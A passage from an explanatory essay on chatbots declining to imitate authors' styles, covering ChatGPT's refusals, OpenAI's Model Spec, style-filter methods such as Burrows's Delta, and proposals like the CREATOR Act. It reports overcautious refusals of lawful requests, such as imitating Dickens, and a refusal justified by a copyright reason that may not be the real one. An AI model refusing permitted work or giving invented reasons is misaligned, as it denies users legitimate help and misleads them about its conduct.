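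A user who asked for a Ruth Pallister story might therefore get a sentence declining to copy her voice, followed by a ghost story. That story could resemble output A, the generic ghost story, or output B, which sounds like her, depending on how many of her habits the model kept. A seems more likely, because Hajdari reports that the substitutes often read flatter than the authors they replace. She also points out that users may still get an imitation by describing an author's style without naming the author.

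### The reason ChatGPT gave

ChatGPT told Engadget that it couldn't closely imitate Christie because her works were still in copyright. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to all authors whose work is still in copyright. That would explain the refusal for Christie, who died in 1976, and it fits Keverenge's finding that ChatGPT would still write like Shakespeare and Marlowe. But it doesn't explain the refusal for Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels are in the public domain.

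Copyright is a weak reason to refuse even for Christie. In the United States, it has expired on everything published before 1931, including *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, so only some of her books are still protected there. Even for those, copyright gives no direct reason to refuse to imitate her style alone.

One possible explanation is chance, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently on different occasions and the journalists each reported only a handful of requests. Another is that ChatGPT had learned a general tendency to decline requests that name an author and applied it unevenly. Its remark about copyright is generated text rather than an OpenAI policy statement, and a model can generate a plausible reason that has little to do with why it refused. OpenAI did not respond when Ars Technica asked about the change.

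It is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses these requests in December 2026. The Spanish magazine Jot Down described the restriction in *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT* (2026) as covering all writers, living or dead. It published the essay on August 24 but had last edited it on August 6, and no later test appears to be public. OpenAI often replaces the models behind ChatGPT, and a new model may not refuse the same requests.

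### Differences between chatbots

The five chatbots in No Latency's audit followed no common rule. ChatGPT and Perplexity both declined to imitate living authors and offered an alternative. Perplexity was the strictest because, according to Keverenge, it also refused to imitate dead authors. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the imitations but added caveats, for example about originality. Google's Gemini wrote them without caveats.

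The audit covered 35 responses, an average of seven per chatbot. That is enough to show that Gemini and ChatGPT behaved differently, but not to estimate how often either would refuse. The chatbots may also have changed since July.

The Next Web takes the variation as a sign that the refusals reflect company policy, not a lack of ability. Copilot's results support this, since Microsoft has long built it partly on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT's own history is better evidence, because it went from imitating Dickens to refusing to within weeks and is unlikely to have lost the ability in that time.

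### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls a "formal framework for model behavior". The rule on creators in the October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* is a single sentence, which requires the assistant to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on its models can switch it off.

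In one of the rule's two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright, and the approved answer declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the song's themes. In the other, a user asks for a news article behind a paywall. Both users want a particular text rather than an imitation of its author. OpenAI could still argue that the rule covers imitation, because "respect creators" is broader than respecting their legal rights. But a user who read the rule and its examples could not have predicted that ChatGPT would refuse to write like Dickens.

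OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then. The Next Web found no rule on authors' styles in the December 2025 version. OpenAI revised it again on August 18, 2026, after the refusals had made the news. The summary of that revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with some "small changes", but not style. The notes also have no July or August entry on the refusals, although a March entry announced that one model would write fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".

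The form of ChatGPT's refusals follows the Model Spec, in which OpenAI tells the model to decline prohibited help with an acceptable goal and suggest another way to reach that goal. Writing a ghost story is an acceptable goal, so ChatGPT declines to copy the named author and offers a story with similar qualities.

### Image rules

OpenAI was much more open about its restrictions on pictures. Its 2023 system card for the image generator DALL·E 3, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards, included a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* that OpenAI adopted the same rule when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. The company acknowledged that imitating named artists had raised concerns among creative workers.

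That release is best known for the pictures people made in the style of Studio Ghibli. Users uploaded photographs and asked ChatGPT to redraw them as scenes from *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a Ghibli-style image as his profile picture on X.

Despite Jackson's headline, the refusal did not cover everything people were doing, because it applied to the style of "a living artist" and Studio Ghibli is a company. As worded, the rule would block a request that named the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive, but not one that named the studio, even if the user wanted the same picture. A similar rule for prose would have the same gap, because a user could ask for a story in the style of *The Ferry Register* without naming Pallister.

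The image rule also has a different cut-off from the text refusals. It stops applying when the artist dies, while copyright usually lasts decades longer. This suggests the rule is meant to protect working artists more than copyright owners. ChatGPT's reply about Christie relied on copyright, but neither approach explains its refusal for Dickens, who is dead and whose work is out of copyright.

### Checking the request

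OpenAI has not said what makes ChatGPT refuse style requests. A developer can make a chatbot refuse them in several ways, each of which fails differently. Three of these act on the user's request, before there is a story to compare with an author's books.

The simplest style filter looks for authors' names. The developer compiles a list of names, including common misspellings and variants. When a request arrives, a program converts it to a standard form, for instance by making it lowercase and removing accents, and searches it for the listed names. To avoid blocking a question about a listed author's life, the program can also look for a nearby phrase such as "in the style of" or "write like". If it finds both, it blocks the request or tells the model to offer something else.

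Name matching takes little compute, and it is easy to check because the developer can see which entry caused a refusal. Users can easily avoid it by describing a writer instead of naming her, as in "the woman who wrote *The Ferry Register*". It can also block requests for something other than a listed writer's style, such as "Write like a critic who hates Ruth Pallister", which contains both her name and the phrase "write like".

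A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, can handle many of these cases. The developer collects thousands of requests, has people or another model mark which ones ask for an author's style, and trains the classifier on them. The classifier then gives each new request a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score at which to refuse. A good classifier would give a high score to a request that describes Pallister and a low score to the harmless request about the critic.

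A classifier would have trouble classifying a request that lists an author's stylistic habits without naming her. The user may be trying to get around the filter or may simply want to write that way, and the two requests could be identical. A pasted page with the instruction "continue in this voice" is just as ambiguous, because the page might be the user's own draft. If the classifier refused all such requests, it would block a large amount of ordinary help with writing.

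The third way is to train the model itself to refuse. The developer writes a guideline and collects requests that fall under it. For each request, people or another model write a good answer, such as a polite refusal that offers a different story. The developer trains the model on these answers, or has it generate several answers and rewards the better ones. Afterwards the model tends to refuse similar requests without using a list or a separate program.

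A model trained this way can also refuse to imitate authors who never appeared in the examples, which protects little-known novelists whom a list would miss. But it may refuse too broadly. If most of the examples concern living novelists, the model might learn to refuse requests to imitate any novelist, and so refuse to imitate Dickens but not Shakespeare. That would match the July reports, though there are far too few of them to show that this happened.

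A developer can get a similar effect without retraining by adding an instruction to the start of every conversation. This takes minutes, so it could plausibly explain a change as quick as ChatGPT's. The model still has to interpret the instruction, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Checking the story

The fourth way is to let the model write the story and then compare it with the author's books. To do this for Pallister, a developer would:

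1. Obtain her novels and turn them into a profile, which is a list of numbers describing how she writes.
2. Calculate the same numbers for each new story.
3. Measure the distance between the story and her profile.
4. Block or rewrite the story if the distance is below a chosen cut-off.

This can catch output B even if the user never mentioned her. The developer needs her books to make the profile but doesn't have to keep them afterwards, and the profile, a list of word frequencies, contains none of her sentences. The check can't run until the model has written enough to measure, but chatbots usually display text as they write it.

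All four methods are style-level filters. An expression-level filter usually divides protected books into overlapping runs of words, stores a code for each run, and checks whether any run in the output has one of those codes. A filter that looks for twenty-word runs will find the copied passages in output D and ignore output B.

A filter that looked for matching runs of five words would flag many ordinary phrases, while one that looked for runs of fifty would miss most of the overlap that Liu and colleagues found in their fine-tuned models. No run length would catch output C, so a developer would need a second program that extracts the characters and events from a story and compares them with those in Pallister's novels. The developer would then have to decide, as courts do, how much similarity is too much.

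| Control | A: generic ghost story | B: her style, new plot | C: her plot, new sentences | D: copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any check on the request | Blocks it if the user named her | Blocks it if the user named her | Blocks it if the user named her | Blocks it if the user named her |
| Comparison with her style | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the prose sounds like her | Usually blocks it |
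| Search for copied wording | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Comparison with her plots | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it if the plots are close enough | Blocks it if the passages include enough plot |

The table shows what each control would do if it worked perfectly. The comparison with Pallister's style is the hardest to get right, because someone has to find a way to score how much a text sounds like her.

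### Measuring the distance with Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, the method behind Scientific American's comparison of chatbots, is the best-known measure of stylistic distance. The literary scholar John Burrows introduced it in 2002. It relies on very common words because writers choose them mostly out of habit and use them whatever the subject.

The method starts with a reference collection, such as a hundred novels by different authors. For each common word, it needs the word's average frequency in the collection and its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency typically varies from book to book. A text's frequency for the word then becomes a z-score:

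z = (frequency in the text − average frequency) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score of 2 for "and" means that the text uses "and" more than the average novel does, by two standard deviations. Without this step, the most frequent words would dominate the result. Delta is the average gap between two texts' z-scores, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative. For texts A and B and n common words:

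Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here zᵢ(A) is text A's z-score for word number i, and Σ adds up the gaps for all n words. In the invented example below, n is 3, although real studies usually use a hundred words or more. The frequencies are percentages of all the words in a text.

| Word | Average novel | Standard deviation | Pallister's novels | Output B | Output A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
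| the | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 (z = 0.5) | 5.8 (z = 1.0) | 4.6 (z = −0.5) |
| and | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 (z = 2.0) | 3.7 (z = 1.4) | 2.9 (z = −0.2) |
| of | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 (z = −1.4) | 1.9 (z = −1.2) | 2.7 (z = 0.4) |

The gaps between Pallister's novels and output B are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, so Delta is 1.3 ÷ 3, or about 0.43. The gaps for output A are 1.0, 2.2 and 1.8, so Delta is 5.0 ÷ 3, or about 1.67. A filter that blocks outputs with a Delta below 1 would block B and allow A.

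The method gives no reason to set the cut-off at 1. Delta values depend on the word list and the reference collection. In Scientific American's comparison, even a sample of ChatGPT's writing was more than twice as far from ChatGPT's own collection as Pallister is from her imitator in this example. Researchers mostly use Delta to find which of several candidates is closest to a disputed text, which only requires ranking the distances, but a filter also needs a cut-off for when the closest author is too close.

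Delta also ignores most of what a reader would notice. It counts how often "and" appears, but not whether the word joins the clauses of one long sentence after a run of short ones. It doesn't measure imagery, such as a comparison of ghosts to damp laundry. Developers could use newer methods, in which a neural network learns to place texts by the same author close together. These can detect more, but it is harder to explain to a user why they blocked a story.

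### Short texts

Delta works best on long texts because word frequencies in short ones vary a lot by chance. Suppose 4% of Pallister's words are "and". A 100,000-word novel would contain about 4,000, and chance would typically change that by about 60, which hardly affects the percentage. A 300-word passage would contain about 12, give or take 3 or 4, so "and" could easily make up 3% or 5% of the passage even if she wrote it.

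In the example above, a fall from 4% to 3% would lower her z-score for "and" from 2 to 0, the average novel's score. Comparing more words helps because some of the chance differences cancel out, but many common words would appear only once or twice in a passage that short, or not at all. A style filter would often have to judge such passages, since people ask chatbots for openings and single scenes as well as whole stories.

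Newer software is more accurate. When given one same-author pair and one different-author pair of product reviews, each about 700 words long, Gupta and Ishihara's software picked out the same-author pair about 96 times in 100. A filter, however, has to judge a single text by applying a cut-off. If the distances for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 90% of the same-author pairs would also flag about 12% of the different-author pairs.

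A filter that recognises an author's own writing may still miss imitations of it. Gupta and Ishihara's software rejected most of the AI imitations as too unlike the reviewer's writing, so a filter with the same standard would have let them through. The classifier WashU describes raises a similar problem, because it was trained to distinguish real texts from GPT's imitations. A filter that recognised only the real Dickens could correctly classify an imitation as not his, and so allow it.

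A developer could instead train the filter on imitations, which a model can produce in any quantity, but someone would have to label which ones are too close. Even expert readers in the 50-author experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues often disagreed about style, so many labels would be open to dispute.

### False flags

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes if most of the stories it checks aren't imitations. Suppose a chatbot writes a million stories, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) closely imitate a living author. A filter that catches 90% of the imitations and wrongly flags 2% of the other stories would flag 4,500 stories correctly and 19,900 by mistake.

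- Correct flags: 90% of 5,000 = 4,500
- False flags: 2% of 995,000 = 19,900

More than four out of five flags would be wrong, and the filter would still miss 500 imitations. To make at least half of the flags correct, the developer would have to reduce the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.45% without catching fewer imitations. At the 12% false-flag rate estimated from the product reviews, the filter would raise nearly 120,000 false flags, and fewer than 4% of all flags would be correct.

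Those figures are for a filter that runs a single test, but a filter that protects many authors has to compare each story with all of them. Suppose the developer lists 10,000 authors and each comparison wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent texts. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent text matches no author is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the filter would wrongly flag about 63% of innocent texts.

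If errors were independent, the developer would need a false-flag rate of about one in a million for each author to keep the overall rate at 1%. Real errors would not be independent. A plain thriller that resembles one writer of plain thrillers probably resembles several others, so the false matches would cluster on fewer texts and the overall rate would be below 63%. But the writers of those texts would be blocked repeatedly, just because they write in a common style.

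Such figures may make developers more inclined to check the request. If the user has named Pallister, the filter has to compare the story with only one author, and the story is much more likely to be an imitation. Suppose half of 10,000 such stories are close imitations. With the same 90% and 2% rates, the filter would correctly flag 4,500 stories and wrongly flag only 100.

A developer could therefore use the name to decide which stories to check, and block only those that are too close. Unlike a named-author refusal, this would let output A through even if the user had asked for Pallister. It would not stop a user from getting output B by describing her short sentences and damp ghosts without naming her.

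## Should the law give authors a right over their style?

Existing law rarely stops anyone from selling output B, the story that sounds like Ruth Pallister but has its own plot and sentences, as long as the seller doesn't use her name. Preventing such sales would require a new right over style. Members of the US Congress proposed one in June 2026, but only for visual artists. The case for such a right is stronger for illustrators than for novelists. A right broad enough to stop output B would also cause problems for people who write their own books.

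### Arguments for a right

The economic argument resembles the usual one for copyright. Developing a style takes years, and a chatbot can imitate it in seconds. If imitators can sell the results without doing that work, fewer people will think it worth developing a style. Adobe, which sells design software and AI image tools, argues in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) that one prompt can now flood the market with imitations of an artist at no cost. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Imitating Artist 'Style' Drives Call to Rethink Copyright Law* that imitation had never been so good or so cheap. He worried most about mid-range artists. Fans of a star want the star's own work, but a magazine editor who used to hire a little-known illustrator can generate pictures in her style instead.

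Brauneis's example suggests why the argument is weaker for novelists. An illustrator's clients often pay for her style itself, applied to whatever subject they need. Pallister sells finished books, which copyright already protects, so an imitation costs her money only if people read it instead of buying one of her novels. There is little direct evidence of that so far, and established authors have not stopped publishing. Novelists also developed distinctive styles for centuries without owning them. The argument could become stronger if chatbots learn to write whole novels that her readers like as much as hers.

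A second argument is about consent. The Authors Guild told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI was "appropriating a part of their personality", referring to authors who had spent years developing a voice. An anonymous artist told the Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. According to Adobe, an AI company approached Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, with AI-generated imitations of her work to show off its technology.

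McKernan's complaint is serious, but much of the harm came from the use of her name, because people who searched for her found a picture she hadn't made. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson told the Office that trademark law and the right of publicity could deal with this kind of harm more easily than copyright. Lara's case is closer to pure imitation, since she knew the pictures weren't hers. If she objects that the company copied her illustrations to train its model, copyright law can address the copying without giving her a right over style. If she objects only to the resemblance, she is asking for a kind of consent that artists have never needed from the people who influenced them.

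Supporters also say that the old rule made sense only while imitation was slow, because a human imitator needed talent and months of work, which limited the damage. But courts left techniques free because other people need them for their own work, and people still need them. The rule did not depend on techniques being hard to copy, since any clerk could have copied the bookkeeping system in *Baker v. Selden*.

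The argument from speed does support a narrower right that applies only to machines. Under such a right, a story could be unlawful if a chatbot wrote it but lawful if a person wrote the same words. US copyright in sound recordings already depends on how someone made the copy. Sampling a recording can infringe its copyright, but hiring musicians to imitate the sounds does not infringe that copyright, however close they get.

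### Arguments against a right

Writers learn by imitating other writers, and Adobe accepts that artists have always learned from one another. A young novelist might borrow Pallister's rhythm for two books before developing her own style. A general right over style could make both books unlawful. A right that covered only imitation by AI would not affect her unless she used a chatbot for part of the draft.

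A style's boundaries are also hard to define. Samuelson argued that a style people can identify only by considering several works together is "far too abstract" for copyright. Supporters of a style right can answer that juries already apply vague tests, including substantial similarity. But a writer worried about that test can read the book she might be copying, whereas to avoid Pallister's style she would have to read nine novels and guess how many of their stylistic features she is allowed to use.

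Deciding who owns a style is no easier. Pallister did not invent long sentences with clauses joined by "and", which are common in the King James Bible. Suppose she took her comparisons of ghosts to laundry from Ida Crane, an invented novelist whose books are out of print. If the right belonged to whoever first combined these features, judges would have to settle questions of literary history, and Pallister might lose. If it belonged to the writer the public associates with the style, Pallister could own what Crane created because she sold more books.

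A company may also end up owning the right if authors can sell it. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision Not Panic* argues that the trade groups campaigning against AI companies have long sought rules that mainly benefit record labels, publishers and other media companies. A publisher with more bargaining power than Pallister could demand the right to her style along with her next novel. Her heirs could keep objecting to other people's ghost stories after her death. Congress could prevent much of this by banning sales of the right and ending it when the author dies.

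The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that restricting something as "elusive" as style would undermine the cultural progress that copyright is meant to encourage. Google made a similar point, though it has an obvious interest as the developer of Gemini. Supporters of a style right usually propose exceptions for parody and criticism, but these would not help someone who wrote output B out of admiration, because the story neither mocks Pallister nor comments on her. Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries, quoted in Reason, raised a related objection to an early bill on digital replicas. She said that a list of permitted uses offers certainty about those uses but lacks the flexibility of fair use.

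### Why the Copyright Office declined to recommend one

In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, the U.S. Copyright Office called artists' concerns serious and said artists should have appropriate remedies. But it advised against protecting style in a federal law on replicas, because copyright excludes ideas, an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from a particular work, and later creators should be free to build on it.

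The Office also thought existing law, including copyright and the Lanham Act, might be enough. It noted that courts had treated an athlete's style of play and a singer's performing style as part of the person's identity. It added that some developers were already blocking requests for pictures in the style of living artists.

These reassurances are less convincing for novelists. The identity cases the Office cited concerned performers, whom the public recognises by sight or sound. The Office also quoted the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, as saying that mimicking a creator's writing style may be an unfair practice. But the Commission was thinking especially of cases that also involve a "copyright violation". A publisher who sold output B under another writer's name, without mentioning Pallister, would probably not be liable under any of these laws. The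 Office's better reason for refusing was that other writers need to be able to use the same techniques.

The Office said it might reconsider if existing protections proved inadequate. It does not appear to have reconsidered, although its 2025 report on AI training accepted that stylistic imitation can harm an author's market.

### The CREATOR Act

Adobe has wanted Congress to act since 2023, when Dana Rao, then its general counsel, asked senators for a federal right against people who intentionally impersonate an artist's "style or likeness", according to Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI*. Rao called the proposal the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act and was most concerned about imitators who use AI to compete directly with the artist, as The Fashion Law reported.

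A version of that idea is now before Congress. Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, introduced the *CREATOR Act* (2026) with Democratic co-sponsors on June 2, 2026, and the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the official record of H.R. 9112. The bill would cover only still images, such as paintings, illustrations and photographs. It would not help Pallister, but it is the most detailed model for a law that could.

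The bill would give a visual artist control over "stylistic impersonation", which has three main elements:

1. Someone made the picture wholly or materially with AI.
2. Someone configured, prompted or marketed the AI system to imitate visual traits that the public associates with the artist.
3. The picture combines those traits in a way likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or "to affect the commercial market" for the artist's work.

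Adobe says the bill is aimed at people who fake an artist's identity. But because the third element uses the word "or", a picture could qualify without deceiving anyone if it was likely to take some of the artist's customers. The bill would therefore create a right against competition in a style as well as against impersonation.

Adobe also says that the bill targets commercial conduct and does not restrict fan work. However, the bill covers anyone who knowingly distributes an impersonation to the public, "whether for sale or otherwise", which seems to include posting it online for free. The exceptions cover parody, commentary, teaching, news and similar uses, but do not mention fan work. A fan could rely on the bill's statement that it doesn't restrict speech protected by the First Amendment, but would have to win that argument in court.

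AI developers would face much less risk, because the provider of a general-purpose system would be liable only if it had both configured the system to imitate an identified artist and expressly marketed it for that purpose. Neither the system's ability to imitate an artist nor a user's request for an imitation would be enough. Van Duyne told Axios (*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*, 2026) that technology platforms largely supported the bill. Their support is understandable, since the bill would place most of the risk on their customers.

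If Congress extended the bill to prose without changing anything else, a reader could ask a chatbot for output B and keep it. Selling it would be risky, because the prompt would show an intention to imitate Pallister and the story might compete with her books. Statutory damages for a commercial seller who intentionally imitates an artist run from $10,000 to $100,000 per work, so twenty stories like B could cost a publisher between $200,000 and $2 million. The chatbot's developer would owe nothing, but a company that sold a tool called "Write like Ruth Pallister" could be liable if it had built the tool to imitate her.

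The bill meets some of the objections to a style right. It excludes genres, general influence and work made without AI. Sellers are also liable only if they know that the work impersonates an identified artist, or deliberately avoid finding out. That would protect most writers who happened to sound like Pallister. But the bill does not require the artist to have used the style first. If an heir of Ida Crane used AI to finish one of Crane's novels, Pallister could claim that the traits in it were publicly associated with Pallister herself. The heir might truthfully say that he had never heard of Pallister, but that defence would be much weaker for copies he sold after her lawyer wrote to him.

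Living artists would not have to register their styles, so there would be no list to check before publishing. Van Duyne told Axios that an ordinary person could easily tell when someone was imitating an artist. Her confidence seems misplaced for prose, because expert readers in the 50-author experiment often disagreed about which passage was closer to an author's style. Her co-sponsor Yvette Clarke suggested having an independent arbitrator assess claims, but the bill does not create one.

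People who write without AI could still have their books removed from online shops. A website that hosts users' work could avoid liability by promptly removing whatever an artist complained about. The user could object under penalty of perjury, but the site could not restore the work for at least ten business days, and could choose not to restore it at all. Under a prose version of this rule, a self-published novel could be off sale during the weeks when it would normally sell best. Its author would have to show that no machine wrote it, and AI detectors are not reliable enough to settle this. An artist who knowingly made a false complaint would owe at least $5,000, but one who made an honest mistake might owe nothing.

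The right would last for the artist's life, and its owner could keep renewing it for up to fifty years afterwards. The artist could also sell it. For replicas of a person's voice or face, the Copyright Office had recommended banning outright sales and limiting most licences to five or ten years. Without those limits, an illustrator could sell the right early in her career. She could still draw in her own style by hand, but the buyer might be able to stop her from selling AI-assisted pictures in it.

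The bill also conflicts with the French proposal to treat stylistic resemblance as a clue about training. Under the bill, a system's ability to imitate an artist cannot support any inference that the developer trained it on her work. Illustrators would gain a claim against sellers of imitations but lose that evidence in cases under this law. They could still sue over training under copyright law.

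### Replicas, payments and fine-tuning

The NO FAKES Act has had more support in Congress than the CREATOR Act, but it addresses a different problem. It would give people control over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Members of both houses reintroduced it on May 20, 2026, the fourth time in about three years by the count in Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. While alive, people could license the right but not sell it, and it would end no later than 70 years after death, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). The new version would let users contest removals and would exempt some non-commercial activities of libraries and universities.

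The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, as McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law. If it passed, Pallister could object to an audiobook in a clone of her speaking voice, but not to prose that sounds like hers. The Authors Guild and OpenAI both supported the 2024 Senate version, so an organisation's support for the bill is weak evidence of its position on protecting style.

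Payment schemes would let AI models keep imitating authors' styles. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed one in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). Companies whose systems generate literary and artistic work that could replace human work would pay a levy to collecting societies, which already gather royalties for authors. The societies would use the money to support human creators. Nobody would have to prove that a model had copied a book or that a story was too close to an author's style.

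A levy fits the market evidence better than a style right does, because most of the measured competition comes from AI books in general, and a levy would apply to output A as well as output B. But the money would not go specifically to the authors whom chatbots imitate. Suppose companies paid 1% of $5 billion in revenue, and collecting societies shared the resulting $50 million equally among 50,000 authors. Each author would get $1,000, however often users had requested her style. Paying by the number of requests would be fairer to Pallister, but it would reward famous authors most and would not count requests that described her style without naming her.

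European legislators have concentrated on training. On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for more transparency and licensing, and the European Commission has since begun a review of EU copyright rules that partly concerns generative AI, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*. More licensing could bring novelists some income, but a developer that had licensed Pallister's novels could still let its chatbot write output B unless the licence forbade it.

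Another option is a statute that would require permission only for author-specific fine-tuning, which means training a model on one author's books so that it writes like her. The rule would depend on what someone copied and why, so a judge could look at the training files instead of deciding how much a story resembled Pallister's work. It would not affect human imitators, and it would cover the method that produced the most convincing imitations in blind tests.

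But such a rule would be easy to avoid. Someone could mix Pallister's nine novels with a few by other writers, or paste long samples into a prompt without training anything. A rule based on purpose rather than the number of authors would cover the first workaround but require proof of intent. Private fine-tuning would be hard to detect, though a company selling a Pallister model would have to tell customers what it does. The rule will also matter less if general models learn to imitate authors as well without fine-tuning. US courts could reach a similar result by holding that this kind of copying is not fair use, so a statute would mainly make the rule clearer and available sooner.

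| Proposal | What it covers | Who would be liable or pay | How long it lasts | Main limits | Effect on output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATOR Act | AI imitation of an artist's style in still images | People who knowingly sell or distribute imitations; makers of tools built and marketed for imitation | Life, then up to 50 years | Parody, commentary, teaching, news; work made without AI | None, because it excludes prose |
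| NO FAKES Act | Digital replicas of voice and visual likeness | People and services that make or distribute unauthorised replicas | Life, then up to 70 years | Commentary, parody, some library and university uses | None |
| Senftleben's levy | Human authors' income in general | Companies whose AI output can replace human work | As long as the levy applies | It bans nothing | B stays lawful, and the developer pays |
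| Fine-tuning rule | Copying one author's books to imitate her | Whoever trains the model | Probably the copyright term | Could exempt research and authors who train on their own books | Applies only if a fine-tuned model wrote B |

### Does EU copyright already cover some imitation?

A new right might be unnecessary if some of what people call style imitation already infringes copyright, as Izyumenko argues in *Copyrighting Style?* (August 2026). Izyumenko does not want copyright to protect style, but finds the usual question of whether it should too broad, because an apparent imitation of style may be non-literal copying of protected expression. On this view, the Court of Justice's existing rules on originality and copying are enough to tell the two apart.

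Output C, for example, retells *The Ferry Register* scene by scene, so Pallister's creative choices reappear recognisably in it, even though a seller might call it "a ghost story in the Pallister tradition". Izyumenko's argument works here, and a judge would be wrong to dismiss the claim on the grounds that "style is free".

Output B, by contrast, shares only Pallister's style, so she would still struggle to identify protected expression taken from any one book. Even under Izyumenko's argument, B is probably lawful unless it reuses something as specific as one of Pallister's comparisons, so she would not get the protection that supporters of a style right want.

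The argument may work better for fashion, which Izyumenko also discusses. A cheap imitation of a luxury handbag usually copies one design, and the bag's look is what its designer created. A judge can compare the two bags, but has no single book to compare with output B.

If courts extended non-literal copying to cover output B, they would create a broader right than the CREATOR Act proposes, because EU copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death and applies to people as well as machines. The pastiche exception might excuse an open imitation, but a novelist who had absorbed Pallister's style without acknowledging it could be liable for a book she wrote entirely by herself.

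## Should developers restrict style when the law does not?

A developer can stop its chatbot from writing output B, the story that sounds like Ruth Pallister, without a new law. The objections to letting anyone own a style mostly also apply to a company's rule. But a company can change its rule overnight, may adopt it for its own legal protection, and doesn't have to explain it to users.

### Private rules

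ChatGPT's behaviour changed within two weeks, while the artists suing Midjourney have waited years for a ruling on style. That difference in speed matters if novelists are losing readers to chatbots now. A developer can also test a rule on a small share of users and drop it within a day if too many of them complain, whereas Congress would have to pass another statute to undo a rule it had made.

However, a court has to give reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. A ChatGPT user who thinks a refusal is wrong can complain, but nobody has to answer, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rule. The user can switch to another chatbot, since Gemini still wrote the imitations in July 2026, but switching would stop working if all the large developers adopted the same rule.

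How much this matters depends partly on what a chatbot is for. A magazine editor can turn down pastiches for any reason, and few people would object if a chatbot company did the same with stories it published under its own name. But people also use chatbots much as they use word processors, to write things the company never publishes, and most writers would consider a word processor broken if it wouldn't let them type a parody.

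A company also has an incentive to refuse too much. Suppose it earns one cent from each style request it answers, and one answer in a million leads to a legal claim that costs it $100,000. The expected legal cost is ten cents per answer, so the company saves money by refusing every request, even though almost none would lead to a claim. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because the company would pay for the lawsuit while its users would bear most of the harm from the refusals.

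### Reasons for refusing

OpenAI has not explained its refusals, but most observers suspect it wants to avoid lawsuits. Hajdari suggests that blocking imitation helps the company argue that ChatGPT inspires rather than reproduces. According to The Next Web, one complaint against OpenAI cites the model's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work. Refusals give future plaintiffs fewer examples to cite and might weaken a claim that ChatGPT's imitations dilute the market for an author's books.

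They do nothing about the copies OpenAI made in training, though. They also would not have prevented Anthropic's settlement with authors, which Hajdari mentions too, because it was over pirated books.

The Authors Guild gives an ethical reason. Its *AI Best Practices for Authors* tells writers not to use AI to mimic other writers' styles "in ways that harm the works", and adds that doing so could lead to unfair competition claims. The Next Web leaves out the words about harm when it quotes this advice, but they limit the advice to harmful imitation. The Guild is addressing writers, who know what they plan to do with a story, while a chatbot company usually doesn't. A student's exercise in imitating Pallister's sentences doesn't harm her books, and twenty lookalike novels might, but both can begin with the same request.

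Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers behind the 50-author experiment, suggested two rules for developers in a University of Michigan interview, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026): "refusal protocols" for requests for writing "in the style of" an author, and clear disclosure when AI has written or heavily shaped a text. Dhillon is concerned that imitations could replace authors' own books in the market.

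The proposal doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the most convincing imitations came from fine-tuned models, and a model fine-tuned on Pallister's novels writes like her without anyone typing her name. Refusals would be more useful if newer chatbots can imitate her as closely from a prompt alone.

Dhillon also wants licensing schemes that authors can join or leave. A developer could similarly let authors ask not to be imitated, and refuse only requests to imitate those authors. This would respect Pallister's objection without assuming that every living novelist shares it, but it would not help authors who didn't know they could ask.

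### Objections to refusing

Refusing every request that names an author blocks a lot of lawful writing. A teacher might want the same paragraph in Pallister's style and in another novelist's, so that a class can see what changes. A critic might ask for a fake Pallister opening to find out whether her effects are as easy to achieve as they look. ChatGPT softens its refusals by offering a substitute, but a generic ghost story is useless to a class studying Pallister's long sentences.

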